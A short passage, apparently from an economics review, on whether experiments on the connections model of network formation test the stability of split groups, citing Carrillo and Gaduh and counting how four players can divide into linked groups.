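The most direct test of that argument would be to give people the payoffs of the connections model, require consent for each link, and check whether two separate groups of linked players ever last. None of the experiments above does this. Carrillo and Gaduh chose payoffs that violate one of the argument's premises, and they report that in earlier experiments with consent, the only stable networks were the empty one, the complete one or both. In the other experiments, a player could form a link without the other's consent.

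Very small groups also have few ways to split. Of the 64 networks that four players can form, only the three with two pairs contain more than one linked group. The others that are neither empty nor connected leave out one or two people. Fifty players can divide in many more ways, and the one-way groups split at that size.
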